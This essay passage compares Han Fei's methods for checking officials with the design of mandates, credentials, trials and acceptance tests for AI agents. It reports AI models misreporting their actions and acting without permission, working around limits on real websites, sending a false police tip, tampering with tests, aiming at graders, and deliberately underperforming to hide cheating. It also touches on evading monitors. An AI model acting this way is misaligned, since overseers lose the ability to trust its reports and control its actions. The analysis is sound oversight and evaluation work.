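Han Fei thought that teaching people to be benevolent was as impossible as giving them long life. This objection is weaker for AI, because a developer can change a model's dispositions directly. Xunzi compared moral education to steaming and pressing crooked wood until it is straight, while Han Fei compared law to the woodworker's tools. Training is closer to Xunzi's comparison because it changes the model itself.

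The developer still needs evidence of how the model behaves to find out whether the training worked. The insurer depends on such evidence even more, because it usually cannot shape the character of a model it licenses and so has to judge the agent by what it does.

### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as reported by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it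 was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

Both faults matter a great deal for delegation, because an agent that misreports its actions spoils the record that should decide its promotion, and an agent that doesn't ask permission has in effect promoted itself. A developer that looked only at finished tasks would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra. Trials therefore have to examine how an agent works as well as what it produces.

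OpenAI gave up a launch because of the decision, which suggests that its tests can affect what it releases. But OpenAI also trained the model, set the standard and judged the results. It already had GPT-6 Astra in service, and in November it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted that month in *AI #195*. A developer with no earlier model to fall back on might find it harder to hold back a new one.

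### Why a good record can mislead

Han Fei himself saw one weakness of promotion by record. In chapter 43 he criticises Shang Yang's rule that soldiers could earn offices by cutting off enemy heads. He objects that taking heads requires courage while holding office requires intelligence, so the state might as well make these soldiers doctors or carpenters. Likewise, an agent that processes small claims accurately may be bad at judging a disputed injury.

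Low posts also offer few opportunities for serious wrongdoing, so a magistrate who has never rebelled may be loyal or may simply lack an army. In chapter 39, Han Fei explains that ministers who have not yet made trouble are "still not prepared", in Pines's translation. If he is right, his own system of promotion by record could give high office to a traitor who performs well while he waits for his chance.

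The same problem arises even when an AI agent is not plotting anything. An agent without access to the payment system has had no chance to misuse it. An agent that could always refer hard cases to a person has not shown what it does when nobody answers. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

With AI, the record may even belong to a different model. A magistrate who becomes prime minister is still the same man, but a developer can replace a model with a new version that has almost the same name and behaves worse, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. The insurer should therefore repeat its trial after every update, and perhaps start the new version a step lower. The evidence can also become harder to read. Gonzales (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI called the model better aligned than earlier ones but acknowledged that its written reasoning was harder to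 monitor.

The insurer has one advantage over a king, who could not test a magistrate in a mock kingdom. It can build a copy of its payment system with no real money in it and put the agent through something like Xunzi's temptations there before giving it access to the real system.

### What makes dismissal real

Because trials can mislead, the principal needs to be able to reverse an appointment. A contract may allow the insurer to drop its claims agent at any time, but to use this right it needs a replacement, preferably one that has already passed the same trial. The insurer must also be able to export its data, including the claims files and the reasons for past decisions, in a form the replacement can use. As with shutdown, it needs staff who can do the work in the meantime. The insurer could test all this by switching the agent off for a few days each year.

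Having a replacement may not be enough to make a model easy to dismiss. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they had become attached to its warm manner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Like Tian Chang with his grain, GPT-4o had pleased people enough to gain a following, and that following made it hard to remove, even if it wasn't trying to save itself.

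OpenAI tried again in January 2026, when it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. By then it had given users more control over the warmth and tone of its newer models. Some people protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It probably succeeded because most users had already moved. Those who had not moved lost the model anyway, and a company can likewise lose an agent if the developer retires the model the agent runs on. The insurer therefore needs a replacement, portable data and trained staff even if it never wants to dismiss its agent.

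The US government's attempt to remove Anthropic's models shows how long dismissal can take for a large customer. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused on 26 February 2026. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered that Anthropic's products be removed as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

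That deadline fell on 2 September. More than three weeks later, Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, described the Pentagon as still removing Claude. Lawsuits may explain some of the delay, but the original order allowed about six months, which suggests the Pentagon did not expect to replace Claude quickly.

Two courts reached different conclusions about the government's measures. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that on 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic and called the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation". Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. It blocked the wider campaign, in which the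 government told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. Lin thus separated dismissal from punishment, powers that Han Fei gave to the same ruler. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, considering a different law, voted 2–1 to let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain.

The appeals court's majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. This fear had little to do with Claude's record. The Pentagon could end the contract, but Anthropic controlled Claude's training, so Claude was like a minister with a second master. A replacement from another developer would have the same weakness unless the Pentagon could control its training.

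## Setting the limits of an office

Once a ruler has appointed an official, he has to decide what the official may do. Han Fei answers with a story in *The Two Handles*, chapter 7 of the *Han Feizi*. Marquis Zhao of Han got drunk and fell asleep. The keeper of his hat saw that he was cold and laid a robe over him. When the marquis woke, he was pleased and asked his attendants who had covered him. He then punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his duty and the keeper of the hat for going beyond his. In some editions of the Chinese text, he has the keeper of the hat killed.

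Han Fei adds that the marquis disliked the cold but thought officials intruding on one another's duties was more dangerous. Marquis Zhao ruled Han in the fourth century BCE with Shen Buhai as his chancellor, so the story may reflect Shen's teaching as much as Han Fei's.

### Why the marquis punished a kindness

Han Fei concludes from the story that no minister may gain merit by overstepping his office, and he prescribes death for those who try. Chapter 27 of the *Han Feizi* explains how to divide the offices. Duties should not overlap, because officials will quarrel over them. Nobody should hold a second office, because a man with one job gets better at it. Two men should not pursue the same achievement, because they will fight over the credit.

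The punishment still looks perverse, since the keeper of the hat did nothing but good. Han Fei's own defence is that ministers who keep to their posts cannot band together to help each other. There are other possible reasons. If the marquis had rewarded the man, every servant would have looked for ways to please him outside his own job, and Tian Chang built his following by pleasing people. The kind act also hid the robe keeper's neglect, which a ruler who always wakes up warm may never discover. And it required access more dangerous than the act itself, since a servant who can lay a robe over a sleeping ruler can also smother him.

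The *Guanzi* has a stricter version of the rule, in the same chapter that lists the monarch's six levers. An official who carries out the ruler's order goes unpunished even if it leads to loss or defeat, but one who acts without an order is put to death even if the state profits. Han Fei would not have excused the obedient official so easily, because he wanted to punish ministers who achieved less than they had promised. In the *Guanzi*, ministers should follow the ruler as a shadow follows a body, so all the judgement has to come from the ruler.

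A developer can apply the rule that the keeper of the hat was punished under when scoring an AI agent's attempts in training. If the score depends only on whether the agent finished the task, an agent that exceeds its limits to finish gains merit in Han Fei's sense, and training makes it more likely to exceed them again. A developer who followed Han Fei would mark down such an attempt however good the result.

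### What an agent's mandate should contain

The instruction "pay our invoices" gives an AI agent an office without setting its limits. A usable mandate also specifies the agent's tools, the data it may see, its budget and its hours. It distinguishes reversible actions from irreversible ones and specifies whether the agent may delegate work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a detailed framework for making these choices but does not test it.

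In their view, delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as work, so the delegator should first examine how much harm a failure would do and how easily someone can check the result. Reversibility bears most directly on limits. They want much tighter control over an agent's final actions, such as sending an email, making a trade or deleting a database, than over steps like drafting an email.

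The delegator then keeps dividing the task until it has a way to check each piece, and only then hands the pieces over. Tomašev and colleagues call this "contract-first decomposition". Some pieces go to people, either because no agent is reliable enough or because the work calls for human judgement.

The delegator next chooses who does each piece. Tomašev and colleagues imagine markets in which agents and people bid for work, because they doubt that a central register of agents could grow large enough. The delegator weighs cost, speed, quality and privacy, then agrees a contract with the winning bidder. The contract covers how the delegator will check the work, how often the agent reports, and what happens if either side wants to change the terms. It also sets how much freedom the agent has, from carrying out a narrow specification exactly to setting its own sub-goals. For small, predictable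 tasks, this process takes more effort than it is worth, and the delegator should skip it.

During the work, the delegator watches for reasons to change the arrangement, such as a new objective, an overspent budget or an agent that has stopped responding. If the failure is reversible, the system can pass the work to another agent automatically. If the failure is irreversible and the task is critical, the system has to stop the work or call a person.

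Permissions follow the same division. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing access for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only for the task in hand, sometimes after a person has approved it. A permission should also specify the operation, so that an agent may read certain rows of a database but not change them. When an agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, it passes on only the access needed for that part. The delegator may also restrict which permissions the agent can pass on, since an agent that does a job well may be a poor judge of who else can do it. If an agent starts to behave suspiciously, the system cancels its access and that of every agent below it.

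The task closes when someone verifies the result, which releases any payment and adds to the agent's record. Each agent answers for the sub-agents it used. Because responsibility can still get lost in a long chain, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

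Much of this assumes a market of competing agents, with deposits and self-executing contracts. An insurer that licenses one model does not need such a market. An agent with no property also cannot pay for damage, so its acceptance of liability matters only if a company backs it. Otherwise, the firebreak only makes the agent halt and ask. A company could adopt the rules about reversibility and shrinking permissions now, since they do not require a market.

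### Credentials that carry the limits

When an agent arrives at a bank's website, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and what that person has authorised, but it cannot see the mandate written in the agent's instructions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) presents a credential designed to give the bank this information. The credential is built on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let a user give a calendar service access to her airline bookings.

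The user first logs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there. She then issues a delegation token, a digitally signed document that authorises the agent to act for her. This token refers to two others. One identifies the user, as in an ordinary login, and the other identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and weaknesses. The delegation token states the limits of the agent's authority and includes an expiry time and a way to revoke the token. Any service that trusts the identity provider can check all three tokens before it lets the agent do anything.

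The description of the agent matters because a service may otherwise assume the agent can do more than it can. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent on a medical portal. The portal gives the agent a patient's whole file, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent cannot process, and the agent makes a diagnosis from the rest. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use everything. If the credential had listed the agent's limitation, the portal could have requested a human review of the video.

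South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources. It is hard to list every action included in a task such as "draft a financial report". Resources such as folders, databases and websites are easier to list, and ordinary software can block access to them regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions. They therefore recommend building on resource limits. Plain-language rules are easier to write, but people and models may interpret terms such as "sensitive data" differently.

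South and colleagues propose a compromise in which the user writes the rules in plain language and an AI model translates them into formal ones. The user then corrects and approves the translation, and conventional software enforces it. They leave open how reliably models would translate, so the approach relies heavily on the user's check, which a user who cannot read the formal rules cannot carry out.

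The same weakness appears when agents delegate to each other. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes cryptographic methods that prevent a sub-agent from receiving more access than its creator has. But a model may still choose what access to pass on, so a valid credential can contain a badly chosen limit. Revocation is also harder when several agents share a sub-agent. Under VERA, one of the systems in the survey, the sub-agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of authority to it remains valid, so someone who withdraws her own authorisation cannot assume that the sub-agent has stopped working.

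### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose the insurer adds a second agent to pay garages, law firms and other suppliers. Its mandate might look like this, with illustrative figures.

| Limit | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Task | Pay invoices from approved suppliers that match an order and a delivery record to within 2 per cent |
| Tools | Read the invoice mailbox and the supplier records; schedule and cancel payments. No tool for adding suppliers or changing bank details |
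| Data | Supplier records from the past 24 months. No claims files and no payroll |
| Budget | £2,000 per invoice, £5,000 per supplier per week, £20,000 per day in total |
| Time | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on working days, with a credential that expires each evening |
| Reversible actions | Schedule payments 24 hours ahead, and cancel them until they leave the account |
| Irreversible actions | No immediate payments and no deletion of records |
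| Further delegation | Up to three sub-agents, which may read invoices but not schedule payments or create other agents |

A garage bills £1,840 for a repair ordered at £1,820. The difference is 1.1 per cent, so the agent schedules the payment. A law firm's bill for £3,600 is over the limit for one invoice, so the agent prepares the payment and refers it to a person. Another supplier sends three invoices for £1,900 each in the same week. Each is under the invoice limit, but the third would bring the total to £5,700, which is over the weekly limit, so the agent refers that one too. The weekly limit keeps suppliers from avoiding review by splitting a large bill into small ones.

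Then someone emails to say that a garage has changed its bank. This is a common form of fraud, and a persuasive email might well deceive the agent, but the agent has no tool for changing bank details. It puts the invoice on hold, and an employee calls the garage on the number already in the records.

Two copies of the agent could break the daily limit without either copy making a mistake. Say they have already scheduled £18,500 between them. Each copy checks the total, finds £1,500 left and schedules £1,200, which brings the day's payments to £20,900. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this. It reserves the money in a single step, against both the per-payment limit and the overall limit, before it issues a single-use credential. The first copy would reserve its £1,200, leaving £300, and the second copy's request would fail. *Provable Authority* also describes Google's Agent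 Payments Protocol, which ties a signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction, so an agent could not use permission for one invoice to pay another.

These limits cap the losses. If an employee looks through the queue after 6 p.m., she can cancel any of that day's payments before it goes out. If nobody looks, a faulty agent could lose up to £20,000 a day, or £100,000 in a working week, although only to accounts already on the insurer's list. The insurer should base the daily limit on how much it could stand to lose before someone noticed, rather than on how much the agent usually spends.

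### What Claude did on real websites

In practice, AI agents do not always stop when they reach their limits. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, sorts the behaviour of Claude models into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

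According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the behaviours in the report were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. "Most" is a share of the reported behaviours, so it doesn't indicate how often Claude does this across all its work. But the behaviours show that an agent can treat a limit as an obstacle to finishing its task. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) mentions that Claude reused access tokens, which is a reason to use credentials that work only once.

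The best-known case had a different cause. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it used the police form to claim that it might have seen someone near the scene. The police didn't know about the message until Anthropic told them in October, a delay they called unacceptable. They found it in their records marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

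Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the instructions Claude was working under. They barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but left it free to submit other forms. A list of permitted acts would have been safer here than a list of forbidden ones, because an agent that may only read and click links has no permission to submit a form, even if nobody anticipated that it would use a police website.

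Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also notified the agencies involved and said it was changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. Of these measures, only cutting off internet access works without Claude's cooperation, but tests without the live internet are a poorer guide to how Claude will treat real websites.

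### The ruler who freezes

Marquis Zhao kept warm only because the keeper of the hat broke the rule against acting outside his office. If every servant had learned to follow that rule, they would have left him uncovered the next time he fell asleep without a robe. He was drunk and asleep, so he could not order anyone to cover him. Strict limits do the most harm when the principal is unavailable and something happens that nobody planned for.

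The *Guanzi*'s version makes this worse, because an official who sees that an order will end in disaster is safe if he carries it out and risks death if he does anything else. A ruler who wants to hear about problems should not set up that choice. AI agents may also carry out bad orders without objecting, even with no fear of punishment. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate follows without thinking. In a long chain of agents, each may pass on a slightly mistaken request because it breaks no rule. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to query.

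More detailed instructions help only up to a point. The invoice agent's 2 per cent tolerance works for repairs, but it does not cover a garage that replaced a cheaper part with a better one and charged the same. Each extra rule also creates new boundaries to get wrong. This was Xunzi's objection to relying on standards, and adding more standards does not answer it.

Han Fei saw part of the problem himself. In chapter 43 he quotes Shen Buhai's advice that an official should not go beyond his office, and should not speak of matters outside it even if he knows about them. Han Fei accepts the first half as keeping to one's duty but rejects the second, because a ruler relies on the eyes and ears of the whole state and loses them if people who know things keep quiet. An official may therefore speak about matters outside his office but not act on them, so on this reading the keeper of the hat should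 have woken the keeper of the robe.

### Discretion first, review afterwards

Modern governments also depend on subordinates who know more than their masters, but usually give them more discretion than Han Fei would. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for ways to do this safely. Congress creates expert agencies to regulate matters it does not fully understand. The agencies may drift from their purpose, and the courts that review them often know less about the subject. Caputo focuses on using AI to govern AI, for example to propose the level of risk at which a company must test a model more thoroughly, but the legal methods are relevant to delegation in general.

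Under this body of law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The principle need not be a full set of instructions, but it must limit the agency's discretion. On questions of major importance, Congress must say very explicitly what it is delegating. Within those bounds the agency uses its own judgement, but it must consider the whole record of evidence and give its real reasons, not a justification it thought of later. A court can check whether the agency did these things even if the judges cannot tell whether the decision was right. People affected by a new rule can comment before the agency adopts it.

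For four decades, American courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024, and Caputo attributes the change to a concern that agencies had too much autonomy and too little oversight. An agency that interprets its own mandate can enlarge it, and so can an AI agent that decides what its instructions meant. Someone other than the agent should therefore settle disputes about its mandate.

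Caputo would let AI decide how to divide a company's limited capacity for safety testing, as long as it explained its choices and people approved any very large shift. The insurer could treat its invoice agent the same way. The agent might decide whether a better part at the same price matches the order and record its reason, and an employee would review a sample of these decisions each month. If she disagreed with a whole class of them, she could change the rule.

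Review after the event is less adequate for AI agents than for government agencies. Although a court can strike down a regulation, later review cannot recover money that a thief has already spent, and an agent may take thousands of actions before its first review. An agent's explanations may also be false. Caputo hopes that research into how AI models work will let people understand an AI's reasons better than courts understand an agency's, but Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal processing. Until that changes, later review suits decisions that are easy to reverse and would do limited harm if wrong.

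### When to forbid and when to ask

The rule of the hat is right when an unauthorised act could do lasting harm or is part of someone else's job. In those cases the principal should give the agent no credit for a good result and, where possible, should have a system outside the agent block the act. Suppose the invoice agent discovers that the payroll system has failed on payday. The staff need their wages, and the agent has money left in its daily budget. If it found a way to pay them, the payroll team might not learn that its system was broken, and might pay everyone again after repairing it. The agent would also need access to salaries and personal bank details, which is far more dangerous than one late payday.

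But the agent should report the failure at once. When it sees a need outside its mandate, it should escalate rather than stay silent if a person can answer before the delay does much harm. A good referral would give the payroll team the facts and the deadline, and leave the decision to them. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get too many requests approve them without reading, so the insurer should settle common cases in the mandate and have the agent refer only unusual or serious ones.

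In some emergencies, nobody will answer the agent. The common law's emergency exception for human agents is a risky model, because an AI agent with a general power to act in emergencies could treat too many situations as emergencies. It is safer to write a few protective acts into its office beforehand. If the invoice agent suspects at 5 p.m. that a criminal has taken over a supplier's email account, it could freeze every payment to that supplier and alert the finance manager. The freeze may annoy an honest supplier, but an employee can release the payments the next morning.

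## Comparing results with promises

Han Fei uses the story of the hat keeper to illustrate a wider rule that an official should do what he said he would do, no more and no less. Under this rule, a king who knows nothing about bridges can judge the men who build them by comparing their results with their promises.

### Proposal, task and result

In chapters 5 and 7 of the *Han Feizi*, the ruler should make two comparisons after a minister has proposed a task, received it and finished it. He checks whether the accomplishment fits the task and whether the task fits the words of the proposal. He rewards the minister if both fit and otherwise punishes him. Although the ruler bases the task on the proposal, comparing the two would presumably catch a minister who won the task with a bold proposal and then persuaded the ruler to scale it back.

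Goldin gives the example of a king who needs a bridge repaired. The king waits until a minister offers to repair it at a certain cost and by a certain date. That offer becomes the minister's "name", and the king later compares the repair with it. If the king instead looked for the minister who knew most about bridges, every minister who wanted the post would pretend to be an expert. Han Fei says the ruler must also hold his own father and elder brother accountable for the consequences of their advice.

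The term *xingming* means "forms and names". In his introduction to the *Han Feizi*, Watson says Han Fei borrowed it from logicians, who wanted the name of a thing to correspond exactly to the thing. For Han Fei, the form is an official's performance, and the name can be his title, his list of duties or his proposal. Early writers sometimes wrote *xing* with a character that means "punishment", and some later readers took the term that way. The sinologist John Makeham used archaeological evidence to reinterpret the term in a 1990 article, *The Legalist Concept of Hsing-ming*. He also classified Han Fei's theory as "nominal prescriptivism", meaning that the name comes first and prescribes what the deed must be.

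If the name the ruler uses is a title with fixed duties, he has decided what needs doing, but if it is a proposal, the minister has. Goldin compares matching by proposal to a modern call for bids, in which firms compete for a government contract. To win the job, each minister promises as much as he can without risking punishment. But a government today usually specifies the work, whereas Han Fei's ruler lets the ministers define it. Goldin objects that they will neglect problems that offer them no profit, and finds it hard to imagine such a method dealing with overfishing or global warming. Han Fei does not seem to have anticipated this objection.

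### Why Han Fei punishes a better result

Han Fei's ruler punishes ministers whose "small words" are followed by great accomplishments, just as he punishes those whose big words are followed by small ones. Under this rule, a contractor who finished under budget would be penalized. Han Fei explains that the ruler is not displeased at the accomplishment, but considers the mismatch between word and deed too serious a fault for any accomplishment to outweigh.

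Han Fei says little more in defence of punishing ministers who deliver more than they promised, but there is a case for it. A ruler plans on the basis of what his ministers tell him. If a governor promises grain for 10,000 soldiers and then delivers enough for 30,000, the king may already have called off a war he could have fought. The governor has also shown that his promises are not a reliable measure of what he can do. And if the king praised him for the surplus, every minister would learn to promise less than he could deliver.

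A minister who expects to be punished for achieving more than he promised can easily avoid punishment by doing only what he promised or by hiding the extra results.

### What a self-interested official would promise

Neither Han Fei nor Goldin works out how much an official should promise under this rule. An invented example with simple numbers gives an idea.

Suppose the most grain an official can deliver in a year is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 cartloads. He must name a target, *w*, before he knows his capacity. If he delivers exactly *w*, he earns *w*. If he falls short, he earns nothing and pays a fine, *c*. If he has more than *w*, he hides the surplus.

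His capacity will reach the target with probability (100 − *w*)/100 and fall short with probability *w*/100. His expected earnings are therefore

*w* × (100 − *w*)/100 − *c* × *w*/100 = *w*(100 − *c* − *w*)/100.

This is zero when he promises either nothing or 100 − *c*. It is highest halfway between, so his best target is (100 − *c*)/2.

He delivers *w* in years when he can reach the target. In other years he delivers everything he has, which averages *w*/2. Weighting each case by its probability gives an average delivery of *w* − *w*²/200.

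| Fine for falling short | Best promise | Years with a broken promise | Average delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | 37.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 40% | 32 |
| 60 | 20 | 20% | 18 |

If the official always did all he could, he would deliver 50 cartloads on average. Even with no fine, the ruler loses a quarter of that, because the official earns nothing for delivering more than he promised. Tripling the fine from 20 to 60 halves the number of broken promises but cuts the grain from 32 cartloads to 18. A ruler who looked only at whether words and deeds matched would conclude that harsher fines were working. In chapter 6 Han Fei claims that nothing compares to penalties for wiping out sloth, but in this example penalties produce it. With a fine of 100 or more, the official does best to promise nothing.

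This official has no rivals, and Goldin's comparison with bidding suggests adding some as a partial remedy. If several identical officials compete and the ruler accepts the highest promise, they will outbid one another until the promise reaches 100 − *c*, where the job is barely worth having. With a fine of 20, the winner promises 80 and delivers 48 on average, close to the maximum. But he breaks his promise in four years out of five, so the ruler is usually punishing someone who did his best. Competition also gives Han Fei a practical reason to fear cliques, because the promise drops back to 40 if the officials agree not to outbid each other.

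The ruler could also stop punishing surpluses and pay half the usual rate for anything above the target. The official would then have no reason to hide grain, so he would deliver the full 50 on average. With a fine of 20, however, his best promise would be only 20, and the ruler would know less in advance about the harvest. Han Fei's rule therefore makes deliveries more predictable but smaller. That might be worthwhile for a bridge that an army must cross on a certain day, but it seems a bad tradeoff for grain.

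The example leaves out a lot, including how hard the official works and whether he fears death more than a fine. But adding a fear of death would presumably make him even more cautious.

### Plans and acceptance tests for AI agents

A company that sells an AI agent has the same reason as the official to promise little. If its contract has a large penalty for missing a guaranteed level of accuracy, the company will guarantee less. Similarly, if a developer marks an agent down during training whenever it misses a target it set for itself, the agent may learn to set easy targets. Tomašev and colleagues see a related danger in markets where agents have public records, because an agent could improve its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

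In the more useful part of Han Fei's method, the ruler and the minister agree on what counts as success before the work starts. For an AI agent, that means a written plan and acceptance tests. Someone other than the agent should run the tests, and the finished work must pass them before anyone relies on it.

Suppose the insurer wants a coding agent to replace an old program that calculates payouts for car repairs. The agent proposes to reproduce the old program's payouts to the penny, to take less than a second per claim, and to change no other program. An employee accepts the plan. She gives the agent 500 settled claims to work with and keeps another 1,500 on a system it cannot reach. When the agent reports that it has finished, she runs the new program on the 1,500 claims. This would catch a program that passed the agent's own tests only because the agent had stored the 500 correct answers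 in it.

If the new program takes half a second per claim, the agent has beaten its promise, and nobody should mind. But if the agent has also rewritten the fraud checks, the employee should reject that part even if it looks like an improvement, because it is outside the task and she has no test for it. Under Han Fei's rule, both are mismatches, but the insurer needs to object only to the second.

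The insurer can also run the agent on twenty similar tasks and base the target on the results, rather than on the agent's own estimate of what it can do. A king could not test a governor this way, because he could not repeat the governor's year in office. The method works only if the agent tries to do well on those tasks.

An employee can check the work herself only if she has the skill and access. Otherwise, Tomašev and colleagues suggest an outside auditor, which could be a human expert or a specialised AI agent. They also discuss cryptographic proofs that a particular program ran correctly on particular data, and contests in which several agents judge a result and those in the majority share a reward. However, such a proof does not show that it was the right program to run, and a majority of similar models may share the same mistake. A malicious agent might also put instructions in its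 work that trick an AI auditor into approving it.

Acceptance tests work best for software and mathematical proofs, because a machine can check much of what matters. They work badly for open-ended research, because nobody can specify the discovery in advance. Nobody can write a conclusive test for a good logo either, so Tomašev and colleagues would have a person give repeated feedback instead. Many office tasks are in between. The insurer could compare an agent's decisions on disputed injuries with those of experienced staff, but these staff disagree with one another.

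Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task into pieces small enough to test, but this does not always preserve the task's purpose. A letter refusing an insurance claim can pass separate tests for accuracy, length and reading level and still leave a widow unsure whether she can appeal. A version of Goldin's agenda problem also arises. An insurer that delegates whatever it can test will get faster payments and tidier software, but nobody may be working on whether its policies are fair.

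### Passing the test and missing the purpose

AI models sometimes pass a test in a way that defeats its purpose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes several recent cases. When METR, an independent evaluator, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software.

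Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, deliberately induced test tampering in two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, by training them on coding tasks with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and nobody supervised how the models got there. Both learned to edit the files containing the tests. Han Fei's ruler also compared a result with a standard and ignored everything else, but his minister could not rewrite the proposal after the ruler had noted it down. Similarly, an AI agent should not have permission to change its acceptance tests.

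Højmark and colleagues also measured how often two intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 aimed at the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. The versions reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of the test transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. In one case, a model found a hidden grading file and added code unrelated to its task because the file checked for that code. The tests were designed to elicit this behaviour, so the rates do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary work.

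Hiding tests makes them harder to game, but it does not help when a model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic documented an example in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately degraded solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This single episode does not show how common the behaviour is, but it resembles the grain example, in which the official hands in a believable amount and keeps quiet about the rest.

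The model in this case hid that it had cheated, but a model could also hide an ability. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models strategically underperformed on tests of capability and safety while keeping those abilities in other settings. If the insurer's agent did this in its twenty sample tasks, the insurer would set the target too low, and the agent would then meet it every time. Comparing results with promises would not reveal the problem, because both would be low. If a developer made the same mistake when testing for a dangerous ability, the consequences could be much worse than lost output. A good score earned without cheating is fairly strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a poor score is weaker evidence that it lacks one.

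### Siding with the grader

A model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do what people want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what people want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted to tell the two apart. Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to do this. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

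Their method changes what a model believes the grader wants and then measures how its behaviour changes. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy adopts the style its grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

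The researchers made the authorities disagree because, in an earlier attempt, the documents described only one authority and models tended to treat the others as agreeing with it. A model that followed the grader might therefore still have been trying to please the users. The researchers also did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, since a capable model may detect the test and give the answer that makes it look good.

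Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four successive versions of o3 from a single reinforcement learning run, none of which had received safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever of the three it was set against. The increase was clear on some evaluations, while results on others were mixed. Results changed comparatively little across versions when the conflict did not involve the grader, so later versions were not just more responsive to whatever the documents described.

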